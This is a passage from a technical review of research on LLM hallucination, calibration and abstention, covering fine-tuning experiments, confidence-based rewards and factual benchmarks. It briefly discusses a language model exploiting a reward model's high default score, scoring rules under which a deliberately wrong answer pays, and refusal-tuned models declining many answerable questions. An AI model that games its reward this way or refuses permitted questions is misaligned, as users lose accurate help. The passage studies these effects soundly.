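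The example answers in a fine-tuning set may contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such facts on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They sampled 170 answers to each question, with varying prompts, and counted the fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the resulting models on other facts.

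The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the models had learned only a few of the unknown facts. Leaving those facts out made almost no difference at that point. The harm came later, as the models memorised them. Across all the runs, accuracy on the test questions closely followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U.

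Accuracy is in percent, K is the number of known facts the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, memorising all the unknown facts lowers predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

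Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. Accuracy on the facts that the base model knew best fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also suffered on types of fact absent from the fine-tuning set, though the coefficient for U was smaller in size, at −3.0. So memorising the locations of obscure places can make a model less accurate about who founded a company.

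Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from forgetting, since a model would also answer wrongly if new facts had overwritten old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for a related possibility, that after learning new facts a model gives their answers more probability even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

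### Default answers and default scores

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a fine-tuned model says when it lacks the knowledge to answer. They proposed that a model struggles to fit unfamiliar training examples one by one, so it learns a single response that suits them as a group:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i).

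The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. This resembles the best constant that Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in ordinary networks in 2023, but it depends only on the unfamiliar examples.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities approached 50% each for B and C. When the training set used all four letters evenly for both kinds of question, the probabilities approached 25% each.

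Reward models also had a default score for unfamiliar answers. A reward model gave these answers high scores, whether they were right or wrong, if all the unfamiliar examples in its training set were correct, and low scores if they were all incorrect. The high default is more dangerous because a language model trained on these scores can exploit it.

Kang and colleagues therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on text sampled from the pretrained model it was built on. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model are also unfamiliar to the pretrained model, so the sampled text about them contains many errors and gets low scores. They compared this with a reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5, which can state true facts that the smaller model cannot check.

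| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-3.5 data | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model yielded a language model that produced about as many true facts as training with the other reward model, and far fewer false ones. Asked about the little-known show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog and his owner Jimmy, while the conservatively trained model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. Srinivas and colleagues looked for this kind of retreat to less specific claims in base models and mostly did not find it. The conservatively trained model was tested on new subjects, but only on the tasks it was trained on.

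### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Preference training can also directly favour answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each giving a confidence from 0 to 10, chosen at random so that it carried no information about quality. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, for bad answers as well as good ones. Language models that had gone through preference training also stated high confidence more often than their earlier versions, whose stated confidence varied more.

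To test whether the reward model was responsible, Leng and colleagues retrained it to prefer high confidence after the better answer in each pair and low confidence after the worse one. Language models trained with the retrained reward model were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B trained this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than after ordinary preference training. The improvement also appeared across six question sets, including science and common sense, that the preference data did not specifically target.

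Another of their fixes keeps the original reward model. It scores the answer without the confidence line, giving r, and then adds

2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average earns a bonus of 0.8 at 90% confidence and loses 0.8 at 10%. But this bonus is a straight line in s, so its expected value is always highest at one end. If an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1 above average and a 30% chance of scoring 1 below, the expected bonus is 0.8(s − 0.5), and the best confidence to state is 100%. The bonus rewards confidence in the right direction, but it gives no reason to say 70%.

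### Refusal tuning

Kang and colleagues' account of default answers suggests making "I don't know" the default. *R-Tuning* (2023) does this by changing the answers to training questions that the model gets wrong. One version replaces the answer with a refusal, and the main version keeps the correct answer but adds a statement of uncertainty. When given sets of unanswerable questions, the refusing version declined nearly all of them, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely declined.

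Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. Training past the best stopping point no longer reduced accuracy, presumably because the model didn't have to memorise any unknown facts.

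Kang and colleagues found that a model learned to decline unfamiliar questions more often than familiar ones only when its "I don't know" labels matched its own failures. When they attached the same number of labels to random questions, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. Models trained this way probably detect unfamiliarity rather than error, though, since Cheang and colleagues' refusal-trained model often answered questions about familiar people wrongly instead of declining them.

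*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Tuning with several kinds of reinforcement learning. All the models had access to five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The shares are calculated from the paper's accuracy and reliability scores.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
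|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6% | 56.1% | 0.3% |
| R-Tuning | 22.3% | 14.0% | 63.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL: 1 for right, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

R-Tuning removed three quarters of the wrong answers but also about half of the right ones. Rewarding only right answers, with no reward for declining, produced the most right answers and almost no refusals. CalibraRL adds a larger penalty for wrong answers with high token probabilities and a larger reward for declining when the model's other attempts at the same question mostly fail. Compared with TruthRL, it gave about 7 points fewer wrong answers and 7 points fewer right ones, so on this test it was mainly more cautious. The gain was clearer with Qwen2.5 7B, where right answers exceeded wrong ones by 20.9 points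 with CalibraRL and 15.4 with TruthRL, averaged over three question sets.

Zhang and colleagues also report that CalibraRL lowered the ECE of Llama's answer probabilities on Natural Questions from 0.318 to 0.193. But ECE covers only the questions a model answers. A model that declines harder questions will be more accurate on the rest, which can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if its probabilities are no better.

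The learned caution transferred unevenly between question sets. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions, right answers exceeded wrong ones on that set by 14.4 points. Training on TriviaQA instead reduced the margin to 9.7 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, a model trained on the set itself had a margin of 5.1 points, but the model trained on TriviaQA gave more wrong answers than right ones.

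### A reward for honest confidence

Refusal tuning produces a yes-or-no decision. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a number as well, using a proper scoring rule. After its reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and it receives

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

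p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

Suppose the probability p that the model's answer is correct is 0.7. Stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. Stating any number other than p lowers the average reward by the square of the difference.

The best policy under this reward is to give the answer most likely to be right, with an honest confidence. If that answer has probability p of being right, it earns p² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of zero avoids the penalty but earns 0. Under the log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule, the deliberately wrong answer can earn more, because an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that the scheme works for any proper scoring rule whose penalty is suitably bounded.

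They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of text from which they had removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The results for "other sets" below are averages over six datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
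|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier penalty added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. On the other datasets, ECE was about half the base model's but still seven times higher than on HotpotQA, while AUROC was nearly the same as on HotpotQA. The model's ability to rank answers by confidence therefore carried over to new subjects better than its calibration did.

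A model could score well on HotpotQA by checking whether the relevant paragraphs were present, without any knowledge of its own state. The separate classifier, a second language model that reads the question and the written solution, had nearly as high an AUROC on HotpotQA as the trained model. On new subjects, the classifier did much worse than the trained model (0.58 compared with 0.68). The trained model may have used information in its hidden states that the classifier lacked, but Damani and colleagues also suggest that writing out its doubts helped, or that reinforcement learning itself generalizes better.

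They also trained models on mathematics, where the Brier penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. One version was first fine-tuned on 500 example analyses of uncertainty. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

### Five sets of factual questions

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five sets. The reward is the same as Damani and colleagues', since 1 − (q − 1)² equals 2q − q².

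| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4% | 28.0% | 0.407 | 0.164 |
| HotpotQA | 35.7% | 35.6% | 0.459 | 0.085 |
| MuSiQue | 12.1% | 14.4% | 0.543 | 0.089 |
| Natural Questions | 46.5% | 48.2% | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA | 63.9% | 68.4% | 0.242 | 0.211 |

Calibration improved on every set, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the model was still underconfident on some sets and overconfident on others. Its average confidence after training was about 48% on TriviaQA, some 21 points below its accuracy, and about 44% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 16 points above its accuracy. Training had lowered the model's confidence on every set, but that confidence only partly reflected which sets were easy. Pooling the sets lets such errors cancel, which may be why the paper's headline ECE, 0.049, is lower than the figures for four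 of the five sets. All five contain factual questions, so these results don't show whether the trained confidence would be well calibrated in mathematics or programming.

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler way to train stated confidence. Guo and colleagues followed the approach of *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), computing target confidences by grading the model's answers. In a separate comparison, supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE from 0.357 to 0.226, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5% to 21.1%. With the Brier reward, ECE was 0.036 and the share rose to 27.4%. Fitting a single temperature to the untrained model's confidence reduced ECE to 0.185 without changing any answers, but 69% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%.

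Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever a step seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker pays if

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p),

which holds when p is below 4/7, or 57%. After training, the marker appeared in about 82% of responses with wrong answers and 36% of those with right ones. Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this was probably a matter of format. The untrained model wrote the required final answer line in only 59% of its responses, and if only those could count as right, its accuracy on them was about 30%.

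### Targets based on the model's own variation

A right-or-wrong grade says little about how uncertain the model was on a particular question. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, built a finer target by sampling several answers and measuring how much they varied in meaning with a relative of semantic entropy. They converted this entropy into a probability of error, u_cal, by fitting an S-shaped curve to graded answers. The model then read the question and one of its own answers, reasoned about its uncertainty and stated a probability of error u. Its reward was

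1 − max(0.05, |u − u_cal|),

so an estimate within five points of the target earned the full 0.95.

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then tested on new questions from those sets and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.66 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
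| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.83 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.67 |

The training could not affect accuracy, because the changed weights were used only to state confidence in answers the model had already written. On mathematics, the two rewards led to nearly the same AUROC but very different calibration. The model trained on entropy targets was no better at identifying its wrong solutions, but it was better at stating probabilities at about the right overall level.

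Damani and colleagues found that a Brier penalty improved calibration on new subjects, but in Jenane and colleagues' experiment it made calibration on mathematics worse than in the untrained model that reasoned first. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Damani and colleagues trained answers and confidence together and updated all the weights, while Jenane and colleagues trained only the confidence step, through a small add-on. Each main experiment used only one model, so it is too early to say which difference was responsible.

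Entropy targets are the same for every answer to a question, and like semantic entropy they miss mistakes that a model repeats. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) combines the accuracy of sampled answers with the variety of the wrong ones and the frequency of refusals, and reports good transfer across factual question sets.

### Old signals and new ones

Guo and colleagues argue that confidence training mostly exposes a signal the pretrained model already had. They compared hidden states before and after training, at the token where the model states its confidence. On a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two sets of states are arranged identically, every layer scored close to 1. Training the marker changed the hidden states in later layers considerably more, even though both kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts.

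This similarity suggests that the original model already had the information, but a small change along one direction could add a new signal without altering the overall arrangement much. A probe trained on the original model's hidden states gives more direct evidence. It flagged 86% of wrong answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers. Part of this performance could come from detecting which dataset a question came from, since the original model got 64% of TriviaQA questions right but only 12% of MuSiQue questions.

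The trained confidence cannot come only from recognising which dataset a question comes from, because it was also higher for right answers than for wrong ones within each dataset, averaging 55% against 33% on TriviaQA and 39% against 21% on MuSiQue. The difference could still come from how hard each question looks. Training a second model on the same graded answers, as in Xiao and colleagues' test, could help show whether it does.

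## Errors and abstention in released models

Most of the experiments on hidden states and training used fairly small open models. Outsiders usually cannot see the hidden states of the most capable commercial models, so independent evidence about those models comes mainly from asking them questions and counting right, wrong and declined answers.

### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the benchmark's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a name. The models get no documents or search tools,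 and they are warned that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without a reference, the question counts as not attempted. The same goes for a hedged guess. In one of the grading examples, a model writes that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them correct, and gets neither credit nor a penalty.

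If a model gives c right, p partly right and i wrong answers and declines a questions, its net score is

100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

and its hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Its denominator excludes right answers, so it is not the share of a model's answers that are false.

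Suppose models X and Y each get 100 questions and give no partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 53% |
| Y | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25 | 25% | 73% |

X is more accurate by 10 points, but Y has the higher net score by 20 because it gives 10 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses w points, X scores 50 − 45w and Y scores 40 − 15w, so they tie at w = 1/3 and Y scores higher when w is larger. Someone who looks up every answer before using it may lose little from a wrong one and prefer X, while someone who copies drug doses from the answers should prefer Y.

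AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty for an error corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' rule. Other benchmarks penalize errors differently. SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers drew from OpenAI's SimpleQA in 2025, uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted answers that are correct. X and Y would nearly tie on this score, at 0.513 and 0.516. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask for three facts about a person or thing and give one point for each correct fact and one point for abstaining. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if it would get more than one of the three facts right on average.

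A low hallucination rate is easy to achieve on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

### Scores from late 2025 to autumn 2026

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43 on the original question set.

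In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of AA-Omniscience without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

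Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third. For example, Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69%. The table applies the same arithmetic to the published figures of six models.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right, among right and wrong answers |
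|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 and Carbon resemble models X and Y. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but Carbon has a higher net score because it gives far fewer wrong answers. Carbon's lead depends on subtracting a whole point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point, which would give Fable 5.1 about 57 and Carbon about 56, too close to rank given the rounding in the published figures.

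Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when it answered, it was right slightly less often. Haiku knew much less, so most of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. For a user who sees an answer from one of these models, the last column is a better guide than the hallucination rate to whether that answer is likely to be right.

Over the year, Google's leading model went from declining almost no questions to declining more than a third, and its share of wrong answers fell from 41% to 5% even though the newer question set is harder. Publishing some questions doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, and at the launch of v1.1 the 86 models it tested scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

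However, the two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. With 3,000 questions, a score like Fable 5.1's has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%. Its net score was not among the three highest, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The company's overall index of model ability gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, the same as one that answered every question and was right half the time.

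Larger models are not reliably more cautious. Jackson and colleagues found that among open models, accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall.

### Accuracy figures from a developer

Developers also publish their own factual tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro led 15 models on its FACTS benchmarks with 68.8%. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that allow search and 35% lower on questions that test the knowledge stored in the model. Google reported these figures itself and built both the benchmarks and the top-scoring model.

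Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience at the time, which makes Google's result more credible. But its hallucination rate there was 88%, which an accuracy score alone does not show.

### Missing signals and ignored signals

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answered 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly and declined 10. Two different causes could each produce these results. The model may have had an internal signal that its wrong answers were doubtful, but one with too little influence on whether it answered, as in the experiments that alter such signals. Or the wrong answers may have looked the same as right ones inside the model, like the false associations about famous people that probes mostly missed.

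Repeating the questions with a stronger warning would help to distinguish the two. Suppose the model then withdraws 24 of its answers.

| Result | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of withdrawn answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 68 | 22 | 10 | – |
| After, with a useful signal | 60 | 6 | 34 | 33% |
| After, without one | 50 | 16 | 34 | 75% |

If only a third of the withdrawn answers were right, the model had a signal of which answers were likely to be wrong and had not fully used it. If three quarters were right, about the same share as among all its answers, the warning made the model more cautious but no better at choosing when to answer. Even then, the model might have had such a signal and not used it when warned, since Moon's small models often ignored instructions about when to abstain. Artificial Analysis asks each question once, so its scores can't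 distinguish these cases. The scores also describe only how models behave after an explicit invitation to decline, which most users never give.

### Questions about things that do not exist

AA-Omniscience covers real but obscure facts. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) instead covers more than 60,000 invented concepts, so any model that describes one as real has made an error. Jung and Gonen made technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining words and parts of words, and names of events and works, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining phrases. They then discarded every candidate that appeared in a text corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

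Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all of these concepts. They failed to abstain 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Jung and Gonen infer that models are more likely to make something up when the question presupposes that the concept is real.

The models included in these averages differ widely. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 73.3% of all questions, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The next table gives the share of failures for four models on smaller samples, including one model at two reasoning settings.

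| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 4% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model in 2025, shows the expected gap for terms but not for names, so the presupposition in the question isn't the whole explanation.

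The gap may also come from how Jung and Gonen built some of their invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could sensibly infer that the phrase means dermatitis caused by levamisole. The benchmark counts this answer as an error if the model doesn't say it is guessing. Yet the same model, if asked whether the term exists, could correctly reply that it is not an established one. Inferring a meaning from the parts of a term is a less serious fault than inventing the date of a battle.

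A high abstention rate on invented concepts isn't enough either. The models that abstained most on these also tended to decline more often when asked about common, real ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 17% of them.

Results on invented concepts are more useful if they also apply to rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with rates for rare concepts, but at only 0.32 with rates for common ones. We would expect this if the models respond mainly to familiarity, as the probes and the Gemma features suggested. However, some of the correlation could arise because some models and question types produce more abstention overall.

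### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench, released in 2025, tests models on many kinds of questions that they should decline to answer. Jung and Gonen cite its finding that fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. A plausible cause is that the training rewarded only correct answers. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this kind of reward almost eliminated refusals.

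In Jung and Gonen's own tests, too, GPT-OSS 20B and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek did worse on most questions than most of the ordinary open models. But these models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B made fewer errors when it reasoned more, but this is also hard to interpret. Jung and Gonen scored only replies that reached a final answer, and with medium reasoning the model often ran out of tokens first. If this happened mostly on questions it was more likely to get wrong, the scored replies would understate its error rate.

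The finding about reasoning training does not hold for every model. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026, had a hallucination rate of 11% at its high setting. It is unclear from this score what Google changed in training, or whether Carbon is equally cautious with false premises and invented concepts.

### Test questions and everyday questions

Error rates on these benchmarks are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough, and v1.1 then dropped the easiest ones. A model's error rate for a particular user depends on what share of that user's questions are this hard, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose a model is wrong on 22% of such questions and 1% of everyday ones. If one in 20 of a user's questions is of the hard kind, the overall error rate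 is about 2%. For a specialist whose questions are all hard, it is 22%.

The questions are also all in English, draw many of their sources from the United States and Britain, and have short answers that a grader can check. A model that declines to guess a date could still include a doubtful claim in a long answer to a medical question, which might contain a dozen claims.

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots recognise invented concepts, presumably because it returned no matches. They expect it to help less with rare real terms, for which it may return a few loosely related pages. Some hospitals and government bodies also cannot allow web searches, for privacy or security reasons.

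### How readers judge an answer

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether the reader believes it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their trust even when the answers were no more accurate.

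The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that explanations of low-confidence answers began with a statement that the model was unsure. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if the model is confident in a wrong answer, the reworded explanation will sound certain and give readers even more reason to believe the answer.
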